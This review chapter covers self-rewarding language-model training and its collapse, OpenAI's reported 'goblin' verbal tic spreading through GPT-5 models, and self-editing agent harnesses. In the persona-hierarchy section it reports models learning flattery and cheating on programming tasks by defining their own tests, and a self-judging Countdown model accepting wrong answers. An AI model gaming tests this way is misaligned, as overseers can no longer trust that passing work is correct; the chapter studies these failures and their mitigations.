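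These failures suggest that the sharpening account is incomplete, because it treats each problem separately and assumes that the majority answer stays the same. Under those assumptions, the worst result is a model that becomes certain of its initial mistakes. But a model that answers 0 to everything has also abandoned majority answers that were correct. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes 0 more common on some problems can also make it more common on others. Eventually, 0 can become the majority answer on every problem and be rewarded each time.

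### Small and easy problem sets

The number of training problems made a large difference. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 updates with 32 problems per update. Training therefore went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest only slightly more than once.

Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held when the experiment was repeated with three random seeds. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. He et al. suggest that training on few problems changes the model locally without altering its general behaviour.

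Shafayat and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for stable training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model's solutions to each problem soon agree, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from. With a large set, training keeps reaching problems on which the solutions disagree, and the model can easily remove that disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

Training a model on the test problems themselves, without labels, is practical when the set is small, but the benefit is limited. Shafayat and colleagues compared votes over 32 solutions from the model before and after such training, and found a noticeable but small improvement. Much of the training's effect is to make a single answer as good as the result of a vote among the original model's answers.

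Training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. He et al. chose 32 training problems on which the starting model's majority answer across 64 attempts was wrong. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet scores on two competition tests had risen. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the expected answer format. Some early gains in other majority-vote experiments may have the same source, so a rising test score is weak evidence that the model is learning mathematics from the votes.

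Choosing easier problems also delayed collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO where the starting model's votes were most lopsided, which can be selected without true answers. The model kept improving through three passes and reached a level comparable to that of a model trained with true answers on the whole set. This fits the sharpening account if large majorities are more often right. They also found that a developer could stop training near peak performance by holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with known answers. This small set was enough because performance peaked at nearly the same update on every test.

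### Which models last longest

If collapse depends on the starting model, we might learn something about that model from how long collapse takes. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer.

In tests of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed after 14, 19 and 22 updates, and the other four after 112, 128, 172 and 195. Models that lasted longer also improved more when trained on the true answers. The number of updates before collapse predicted this improvement better than the usual approach of sampling many answers and counting how often at least one is right. Training all seven models with true answers used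 5.6 times as many tokens as measuring when they collapsed.

The seven models fall into an early and a late group, so they provide little evidence of how well the measure ranks similar models. He and colleagues say that the measure needs no true answers, but reward accuracy, as they define it, can't be calculated without them.

Earlier training on worked reasoning seems to help a model keep its reward accuracy high. Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for NVIDIA's eight runs. It fell nearly to zero within 200 updates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no such training.

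Rahman and colleagues tested this more directly. With 1,024 training problems, majority voting brought lasting gains only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical training, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. They then trained one version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, and another on the same problems with only the final solutions, before applying reinforcement learning.

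Majority voting then improved the first version substantially but barely helped the second. Training beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains, but only when combined with the worked reasoning. An instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size, without either preparation, either failed to improve or got worse. All these runs used the same reward, so the result depended largely on what the model had learned before the loop started.

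### Labels from a paraphrase

Zhang and colleagues tried to stabilise the loop by changing where the labels come from. Their first remedy has four steps.

1. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question in different words without changing its meaning.
2. The model in training writes eight solutions to the original and eight to the paraphrase.
3. Each group of eight votes separately.
4. The paraphrase's majority answer becomes the label for the original question, and the original's becomes the label for the paraphrase.

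If the wording of a question leads the model into a mistake, the model may avoid it when answering a paraphrase. Suppose the correct answer to problem B is 142, and the model answers 76 in five of eight attempts at the original and 142 in five of eight attempts at the paraphrase. Exchanging labels rewards the three correct solutions to the original, but it also rewards any solution to the paraphrase that ends in 76. The original gets a better label and the paraphrase a worse one. A mistake that doesn't depend on the wording will usually win both votes, and the exchange then has no effect.

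The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on 7,500 MATH problems. The averages are calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, original questions | 58.6% | 38.8% |
| Majority vote, originals and paraphrases, no exchange | 59.8% | 40.0% |
| Originals and paraphrases, labels exchanged | 60.3% | 40.9% |

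More than half of the improvement came from adding the paraphrased questions, and the exchange added less than a point. The exchange kept training stable on MATH, where plain voting collapsed, but the model still collapsed on DAPO's roughly 14,000 English problems.

Exchanging labels between two wordings of a question can't rule out collapse, because a model that answers 0 to both still earns the full reward on both. It does make collapse harder to reach, since the false answer has to spread across differently worded questions. The method also needs a second, larger model to write the paraphrases, so the training loop isn't fully self-contained.

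### An averaged teacher and a frozen one

The second remedy takes the labels from an averaged teacher. The teacher generates eight solutions, their majority answer becomes the label, and the student is rewarded for matching it. The teacher is also the reference model for the KL penalty, so both the labels and the penalty lag behind changes in the student.

The teacher changes more slowly as training continues. At first, each update mixes 99% of the teacher's current weights with 1% of the student's. By the end, the teacher's share is 99.99%.

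Zhang and colleagues also ran this method with a frozen teacher. The third comparison is ordinary majority voting, in which the current model labels its own answers. The table again shows averages calculated from their reported scores on the four mathematics tests.

| Model and training set | Current model labels | Averaged teacher | Frozen teacher | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.6% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
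| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 57.9% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 38.8% | 40.6% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 35.0% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 40.7% |

The averaged teacher beat the frozen one by 1.3 to 2.8 points on average. It won 15 of the 16 individual comparisons and tied the other. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.01% after training on DAPO with an averaged teacher and 88.40% with a frozen one. The tables don't show how much the results vary between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

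The accuracy of the pseudo-labels explains the order. Their accuracy rose steadily during training with the averaged teacher and stayed nearly flat with the frozen one. When the current model supplied the labels, their accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The scores in that column presumably come from versions saved before the collapse, since a collapsed model would have scored far lower.

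The 94.01% on GSM8K is also higher than the 87.19% from training on the true answers. On harder tests, however, training on the true answers gave higher scores than the averaged teacher, with 86.6% against 80.6% on MATH500 and 24.6% against 16.4% on AIME 2024.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two remedies by having an averaged teacher label each question from its paraphrase. The average relative improvement over the averaged teacher alone was only 1.7%.

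### Why freezing lost here and won for images

On long streams of corrupted photographs, classifiers with frozen teachers usually outlasted those with averaged teachers. Training length explains at least part of the difference between these results and those for language models. The language-model training curves cover only about 300 updates. At the rate the averaged teacher changes, the source model's weights still make up about 22% of it at the end, so it never lost its anchor. In the longest image streams, that share was practically zero.

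The language models also trained on a fixed collection of problems, while the image corruptions kept changing. On a fixed collection, what the student learns from one problem can improve the teacher's vote on another, and that remains useful on the next pass. A frozen teacher's votes can't improve this way. The same happened to some extent with images, where slowly moving teachers beat frozen ones on several streams that repeated the same photographs.

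Labels chosen by vote are also less sensitive to errors than labels from a single prediction. If the student starts making an occasional error and the averaged teacher copies it, the label stays the same as long as the error remains a minority of the votes.

This doesn't show that an averaged teacher would stay safe over a longer run. Another 10,000 updates at its slowest speed would reduce the source's share from 22% to about 8%. If the student began answering 0 to every problem, the teacher would eventually do the same. A frozen teacher prevents this because its majority answer varies by problem, so a student that always answered 0 would get almost no reward.

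Shafayat and colleagues had more success with frozen labels. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote once on every problem before they trained it, stored the answers, and used them as labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes and reached comparable scores. They didn't test an averaged teacher, so their result doesn't contradict the later ablation. Stored labels can match the peak of an unstable method and still be worse than labels that improve slowly. The model's earlier mathematical training may also have made its first votes better than a general model's.

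Fixed labels can contain many mistakes and still be useful. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In mathematics and science, Qwen models continued to improve with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. The remaining labels were correct, so this was easier than training with no answer key. But the results suggest that wrong labels alone don't explain the collapses, and that labels that change as the model changes add a separate risk.

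A teacher can also be slow in its labels instead of its weights. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a model to judge which of two answers is better. For each pair, they store the labels from earlier rounds, with +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The new label is the sign of

average of the current votes + average of the stored labels

If the current votes average −0.2 and the stored labels average +0.5, their sum is positive and the label stays at +1. This anchor is strong enough that even a unanimous vote can't immediately reverse a first label. If the first label is +1, the stored average is also +1, so a unanimous vote for −1 brings the sum to zero and there is no label for that round. The label can't change sign until a later round, and training lasted only four passes.

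With this rule, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.2% on five tests of judging, compared with 71.7% for ordinary majority voting and 70.9% before training. A further reward for judgements whose explanations resembled one another raised the average to 73.5%. Liang and colleagues didn't test a completely frozen label, so it's unclear whether the later votes contributed anything.

### When checking is easier than solving

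Developers can avoid the vote on tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A compiler and a set of tests can check a program, Lean can check a formal proof, and a computer can check a proposed integral numerically at a few points. These checks are anchors that work as acceptance tests. He et al. argue that they are a more promising basis for long training than a model's own confidence, because they don't change as the model does. But each check covers only what it tests, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

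The same researchers tried an intermediate arrangement on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 74 from 25, 8, 7 and 3 with 25 × 3 − 8 + 7. There are up to 7,680 ways to combine all the numbers in a set of four different ones, but checking one expression takes a single calculation.

In the experiment, the model wrote an expression and then judged, in response to a second prompt, whether it was correct, and that judgement was the reward. The experiment used two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 puzzles. Both reached higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. Around update 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model found expressions that it wrongly accepted. The accuracy of the judgements then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of truly correct solutions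 continued to rise.

An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80%. It learned with both judging prompts the researchers tried, while the base model learned with only one. A model must be able to follow the instruction to check before it can benefit from checking being easy.

He and colleagues count this as an external reward, but the model itself is the judge, and its standards can change with every update. The rules of arithmetic stay fixed, but nothing forces the model to apply them correctly. An accuracy just above 0.5 could also be little better than guessing, depending on how many expressions were correct. The comparison also favored self-checking, because the alternative was one of the two entropy rewards that had already failed through repetition. Majority voting had lasted longer than both.

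## The spread of "goblin" through OpenAI's GPT-5 models

The language models that rewarded themselves collapsed within a few hundred updates, and the failure was obvious from their test scores. In OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which run ChatGPT, a reward caused a much smaller fault that lasted through several releases before anyone found its source. The models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported, including one that described ovens as "filthy little goblins".

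The fullest account of the incident is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which the company published on 29 April.

### How OpenAI found the source

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. It didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

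A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second analysis. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality added a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the conversation. The prompt told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. But a third of the mentions came from responses without Nerdy, so the prompt couldn't be the whole explanation.

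OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score answers with either word higher. It did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets, though this percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

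Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that creature words are more common on tasks with high scores. It doesn't show that the words themselves raised the scores, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI doesn't report rescoring answers with only those words changed. This hardly matters for the drift, since training on the favoured answers makes the words more common either way.

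### Transfer to answers without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without it. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% without it would have risen to about 0.03%.

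OpenAI inferred from this that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, which is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. The parallel rise could also have had a common cause, such as another reward that favoured the same words everywhere. OpenAI's audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out from the rest. A second training run without that reward would have settled the question, but OpenAI doesn't describe one.

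### Model-written answers in the training data

Transfer happens within one training run, but the habit could also pass to later models. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In the loop OpenAI describes, rewards for a playful style favour some answers that contain "goblin", so the model writes the word more often. More answers with the word then enter the fine-tuning data, and a model trained on them becomes still more likely to use it.

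OpenAI's evidence for this loop is that it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The rest of the loop is inference. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the examples a model wrote, or how common the words were in older fine-tuning data. It also doesn't estimate how much of the habit came from transfer and how much from reused answers.

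The two routes need different remedies. Removing the reward stops the training from favouring creatures, but models would still learn the word from any answers already in their training data that use it.

### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Nerdy had produced two thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have cut the total sharply even though the model's weights hadn't changed. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model itself had become less likely to use the word.

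For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it never launched with the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first brought it out.

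Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, he got something that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the day before the company explained it. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and allows them only when they are clearly relevant. The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

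An instruction changes what the model writes but not its weights. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model-comparison site Arena, which gave GPT-5.5 no such instruction, saw the rise in creature words in its own traffic. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the ban, for users who wanted the creature words back.

OpenAI's account gives no measurements from a model trained after the changes to the reward and the data, so it can't show how well they worked. The filter is also specific to creatures, so it wouldn't remove a different verbal tic favoured by another reward.

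### Small models trained to say "goblin"

The incident prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues to reproduce the habit deliberately. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt in every training example. They then tested each model under other prompts to see how far the habit had spread.

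How much goblin mentions spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. Training under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt mostly confined the mentions to that sentence, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

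Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training a habit under a prompt close to the default would change this persona, so the habit would spread. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt before fine-tuning. Across 15 prompts and four habits, including flattery and cheating on code tests, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt was farther from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

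On this account, the effect of the Nerdy reward should have stayed fairly local, but OpenAI found that it spread. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which may explain the discrepancy, trained a model on goblin answers in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with a specific one.

| Training | Goblin rate under the second-stage prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
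| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Most of the spread in the last row came from the first stage. But the second stage added almost 22 percentage points under other prompts, whereas the same training on a fresh model had left that rate at 0.4%. If OpenAI's ordinary training data already contained some mentions of goblins, later training under the Nerdy prompt might have spread them to other prompts in a similar way.

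This is conjecture, and the settings differ considerably. In the experiment, the models learned by copying example answers that all contained the word. OpenAI's models were much larger, and the word appeared in only some of their own rewarded answers.

### Which anchors could have helped

OpenAI doesn't discuss anchors, so the following is an analysis and not a finding of the company's.

Anchoring the default behaviour has the best experimental support. Zhao and colleagues trained models under one system prompt and added a KL penalty for differing from a frozen copy of the starting model, applied only when the model answered without a system prompt. The penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly in both models. Mixing in answers the starting model had written without a system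 prompt worked about as well.

They also compared this anchor with an ordinary KL penalty, in reinforcement learning on programming problems where the model could cheat by defining its own test. The figures are for the prompt used in training.

| Method | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
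| KL penalty without a system prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties nearly eliminated cheating, but the ordinary one also removed most of the gain in accuracy. The accuracy figures are averages of three runs that varied by several points, so the ranking of the two penalties by accuracy is less certain than the drop in cheating.

A penalty of this kind could have limited the transfer from Nerdy training. It would have been less useful against reused answers, because once an answer written under the Nerdy prompt enters the general fine-tuning data, the model is trained to produce the word along with the rest of the answer. Keeping human-written answers in that data would make the word rarer but would not remove it.

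The choice of reference model also matters. If OpenAI had anchored GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4, which already had the habit of mentioning goblins, the penalty would have discouraged GPT-5.5 from losing it. An older reference might be free of the habit, although OpenAI thinks it may have started before GPT-5.1. An older reference would also hold the new model to older behaviour in every other respect.

Even with a clean reference, the divergence from it might barely increase when one rare word becomes more common. In the following made-up example, the original model uses "goblin" in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and the rate rises by 175% in each generation while nothing else changes. The divergences are in nats per answer.

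| Generation | Answers with "goblin", per 1,000 | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 0.008 | 0.044 |

By the third generation the word is about 21 times as common, but the divergence from the original is only 0.044 nats for a whole answer. The ordinary changes between two releases would be large enough to hide it. A typical divergence penalty wouldn't prevent the rise either. With a penalty strength of 0.05, an answer that gets an extra reward of 0.05 for including "goblin" becomes about 2.7 times as likely at the optimum, relative to one that doesn't. That is nearly the whole increase for one generation.

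Counting words would be far more sensitive. A developer could give every new model the same large set of prompts and compare how often each word appears in the answers. OpenAI's 175% figure came from ChatGPT users, whose questions and personality settings change over time. Using a fixed set of prompts removes that variation.

However, there would have to be many prompts, and they would have to resemble real use. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to bring out the habit by asking each model short, single questions ten times. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The article took these results as evidence that the habit wasn't a training artefact, but OpenAI's account soon contradicted that conclusion. The habit showed up mainly in metaphors, and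 questions with one-word answers leave no room for those.

Ten answers are also far too few to measure how often a rare word appears. At the original rate in the table, 1,000 answers would contain about one goblin before the first rise and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers, the counts would be about 10 and 28, a difference much less likely to be chance.

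The developer would need to count every word, because hardly anyone would have put "goblin" on a list in advance. OpenAI checked it only because one researcher happened to notice it. But with 50,000 words and a 1% chance of a false alarm for each, about 500 would be wrongly flagged at every release. Someone would have to read through the largest increases and judge which are tics and which have good reasons.

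A developer that tracks word counts also needs a threshold at which it investigates or holds back a release. OpenAI had the 175% figure in November 2025 but traced the cause only after GPT-5.4 had come out and GPT-5.5 had started training.

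## Agents that rewrite their own prompts and memories

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a database or a file system. OpenAI's staff wrote the instruction that banned goblins in Codex, but an agent can also write its own instructions while its weights stay the same. After each task, it gets feedback on whether it succeeded and edits the text it will read before the next one.

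*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean everything around the model that a self-evolving agent can edit. This includes the system prompt, stored memories, written procedures called skills, and the program that runs the model.

An edit to an agent's prompt or memory takes effect at the next task, whereas retraining a large model after every session would be far too expensive. The frozen weights are also an anchor, since edits can't damage them and deleting all the edits restores the original agent. But the prompts and memories can still drift, because each version influences the episodes the agent uses to write the next one.

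### A rule for every task or a lesson for similar ones

Chen and colleagues compared three methods. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, which the agent reads before every task. ReasoningBank leaves the prompt unchanged and stores a short lesson after each task. Before a new task, it retrieves the one lesson that came from the most similar earlier request. Meta-Harness is the least restricted, because a coding agent proposes changes to the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the program itself.

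Suppose an agent learns from database questions that it should inspect the tables before answering. With GEPA, it also reads that rule when asked to book a flight, and may start looking things up when it should ask for the travel date. With ReasoningBank, it normally sees the lesson only when a request resembles the original questions, which limits the side effects but also the number of tasks that benefit.

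### Four changing streams of tasks

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In BIRD, the agent writes database queries. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), it serves a user by calling software functions, and in ScienceWorld, it does science experiments in a text simulation. Two groups of BFCL tasks use the same functions but need opposite behaviour. The agent has to ask for a missing detail when a request is incomplete, but is penalised for unnecessary questions when the request is complete.

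| Stream | Task groups, in order | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Databases on Formula 1, a programming community and thrombosis | The subject |
| Workflow | Incomplete requests, complete requests | The correct way to respond |
| Domain | ScienceWorld, complete requests, Formula 1 database | The whole environment |
| Compound | Programming database, Formula 1 database, incomplete requests, complete requests | All three, one after another |

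Each group supplied a block of 50 training tasks, and the agent was not told when a new block began. All three methods used Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the only feedback they received was whether each attempt had succeeded. After every block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks from every group in the stream, with 50 test tasks per group (90 for ScienceWorld) and eight attempts at each task.

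### Measuring plasticity and stability

These tests measure the two sides of the stability-plasticity dilemma directly. Plasticity, P, is the improvement on each group by the end of its own block:

P = average over groups of (accuracy after the group's own block − starting accuracy)

Stability, S, counts two kinds of loss. Interference, I, affects groups the agent hasn't trained on yet, and forgetting, F, affects groups it has finished. For each group,

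I = average over checkpoints before its block of max(0, starting accuracy − accuracy at that checkpoint)

F = max(0, accuracy after its own block − accuracy at the end of the stream)

S = −(average over groups of I + F)

The best possible stability is therefore 0, and a gain on one group can't cancel a loss on another.

In the workflow stream, GEPA was 15.5 points above its starting accuracy on incomplete requests after the first block, but only 2.5 points above it at the end, so it forgot 13 points. On complete requests it suffered no interference and finished 6.5 points up. This gives

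P = (15.5 + 6.5)/2 = 11.0

S = −(13.0 + 0)/2 = −6.5

For ReasoningBank, the same calculation gives a plasticity of 8.5 and a stability of about −4.8. Both methods ended the stream 4.5 points above their starting accuracy on average, so GEPA had lost the advantage from its extra learning by then.

The full results, in percentage points, are:

| Stream | ReasoningBank, P | S | GEPA, P | S | Meta-Harness, P | S |
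|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.7 | −1.1 | 1.7 | −4.8 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Workflow | 8.5 | −4.8 | 11.0 | −6.5 | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| Domain | 1.1 | −0.4 | 4.7 | −2.4 | 4.2 | −3.1 |
| Compound | 3.1 | −1.4 | 7.5 | −3.3 | 2.9 | −4.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | −1.9 | 6.2 | −4.3 | 2.2 | −2.1 |

ReasoningBank had the best average stability, but GEPA learned the most in every stream and finished highest overall. GEPA ended 3.7 points above its starting accuracy, compared with 2.5 for ReasoningBank and 1.4 for Meta-Harness. A user who cares only about the final agent might reasonably prefer GEPA, despite its lower stability.

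Chen and colleagues found that higher plasticity went with lower stability across the streams. This is partly due to the definitions, because accuracy after a group's own block enters both P and F, so a lucky test result at that point raises both. A method that learns nothing also has nothing to forget. On average, Meta-Harness did not fit the pattern, since it learned less than ReasoningBank and was slightly less stable.

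### How edits damage other tasks

After the two database blocks of the compound stream, GEPA's prompt included instructions to explore files and test queries. The agent then scored 6.8 points lower than at the start on incomplete requests, which it hadn't yet trained on. It was biased towards looking for the missing detail instead of asking the user.

Later, GEPA condensed seven sections on databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034. By the end of the stream, the agent had lost its 4-point gain on the Formula 1 database. Shorter text doesn't always lead to forgetting, though. The programming database's share of the prompt also shrank, from 100% to 14.7%, but the agent kept 6 of the 7 points it had gained there. In the domain stream, GEPA added new sections without shortening the old ones, and there was no forgetting.

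The workflow stream caused the most direct conflict. Before training, the agent asked for missing details in about 5% of incomplete requests. Training on incomplete requests raised the rate to 29.8%. Training on complete requests then lowered it to 11.2%, because GEPA replaced the instruction to ask with an instruction to act.

ReasoningBank has no shared prompt to overwrite, but it can retrieve the wrong lesson. It always supplies the closest lesson in the store, however distant, so until a group's block begins, that group's tasks retrieve only lessons from other groups. Requiring a minimum similarity would help when tasks are very different, but it would not separate BFCL's complete and incomplete requests. On average, a request's closest match from the other kind was as similar (0.835 to 0.840) as its closest match from the same kind (0.834 to 0.837). By the end of the workflow stream,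 52% of incomplete requests retrieved a lesson learned from complete ones, and 8 of the 12.5 points gained had been lost.

Mixing the groups from the start didn't solve the problem for GEPA either. When the four groups of the compound stream arrived in random order, its final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, as rules for different tasks had to share the limited space in one prompt. ReasoningBank's final gain fell only from 2.8 points to 2.3.

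### The gate in Meta-Harness

Meta-Harness tests each proposed edit on some of the current tasks and keeps it only if accuracy improves. This acceptance gate explains Meta-Harness's high stability in the topic and workflow streams, where the gate rejected at least half of the edits, leaving the harness unchanged for long periods. When the researchers removed the gate and accepted the best candidate at every checkpoint, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow stream.

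The gate doesn't protect earlier groups, because it tests only the current one. In the compound stream, Meta-Harness had learned to ask for missing details on 60.8% of incomplete requests. During the next block, the gate accepted an edit that replaced the instruction to ask with one to act immediately, in the prompt, the memory and the skill files. The agent then asked on 8.5% of incomplete requests, and its accuracy on these requests fell by 10.2 points.

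### GUARD

An obvious improvement is to include earlier tasks in the test. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, do this, and also count the harm an edit does to individual tasks. Their method has no access to correct answers and works as follows:

1. Before each task, the model turns the request and the tool descriptions into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, usually four to eight.
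2. After the attempt, software checks some requirements in a sandbox, and the model judges the others. The score is the percentage met.
3. GUARD separates requirements that the last edit broke from those the agent has never met, and gives the broken ones priority. It tells the model to preserve the rules behind requirements that the agent always meets.
4. The model writes two new versions of the harness. GUARD scores both on the same tasks and sends the better one to the gate.
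5. The gate compares the new version with the current harness. If the new version fails because it harms only a few tasks, the model may narrow the rule with an "if and only if" condition and try once more.

The gate's basic rule is

new mean score − current mean score > harm

where harm is the total number of points lost on tasks that fell by more than 15 points, divided by the number of tasks tested. The mean score already includes those losses, so subtracting them again makes the rule stricter than it looks. Ignoring smaller losses, total gains must be more than twice total losses.

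For example, the gate rejected an edit that raised the mean score on a 24-task test by 6.25 points, a net gain of 150 points. The edit also lowered scores on four tasks by a total of 150 points, so its gains were about 300 points, twice its losses. These experiments used even stricter settings, under which an edit that harmed any task had to be repaired, and the repaired version could harm at most one task.

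### How GUARD reached zero forgetting

Zhang and colleagues tested GUARD on the same four kinds of stream, with Gemini 4 in every role. The test tasks included current tasks and up to ten stored tasks that used the same tools or database.

| Method | Final accuracy | Plasticity | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 69.92% | 0 | 0 |
| RRSI, rewriting without a gate | 67.92% | 4.49 | −8.11 |
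| Meta-Harness | 71.21% | 3.28 | −0.07 |
| GEPA | 72.40% | 2.80 | −1.09 |
| GUARD | 73.22% | 4.55 | 0.00 |

These plasticity figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because GUARD's developers count the change during a group's own block instead of the change since the start. The difference matters most in the workflow stream:

| Task group | Start | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
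| Incomplete requests | 53.33% | 70.00% | 70.00% |
| Complete requests | 76.67% | 70.00% | 70.00% |

Learning to handle incomplete requests lowered the agent's score on complete ones by 6.67 points. The second block didn't reverse the drop because the gate rejected the edit from that block. GUARD's formula gives (16.67 + 0)/2, or about 8.3 points of plasticity, while the formula used by Chen and colleagues gives (16.67 − 6.67)/2, or 5.0. Over all four streams, their formula would reduce GUARD's plasticity score from 4.55 to 3.30. The drop counts as interference rather than forgetting because it happened before the agent had trained on complete requests.

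GUARD avoided forgetting partly by learning less. It accepted edits in nine of the twelve blocks and rejected them in the three blocks of complete requests. Accuracy on those requests could be improved, since GEPA raised it from 76.67% to 83.33% in the domain stream.

The agent also reads only the section of the harness that matches its current tools or database, so in the topic and domain streams, later blocks couldn't change the text that earlier tasks used. When a task and its section were unchanged, the developers reused the stored result, so those tasks showed zero forgetting. This avoids random error from retesting, which had produced 0.59 points of apparent forgetting in an unedited agent.

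The tests were small, with 30 tasks per group and one attempt at each. One task therefore changes a group's score by 3.3 points, and GUARD's lead over GEPA is about 3 successes in 360 attempts. The developers also ran these tests themselves, using one underlying model. Chen and colleagues ran up to 400 attempts per BFCL or database group, but they didn't test GUARD.

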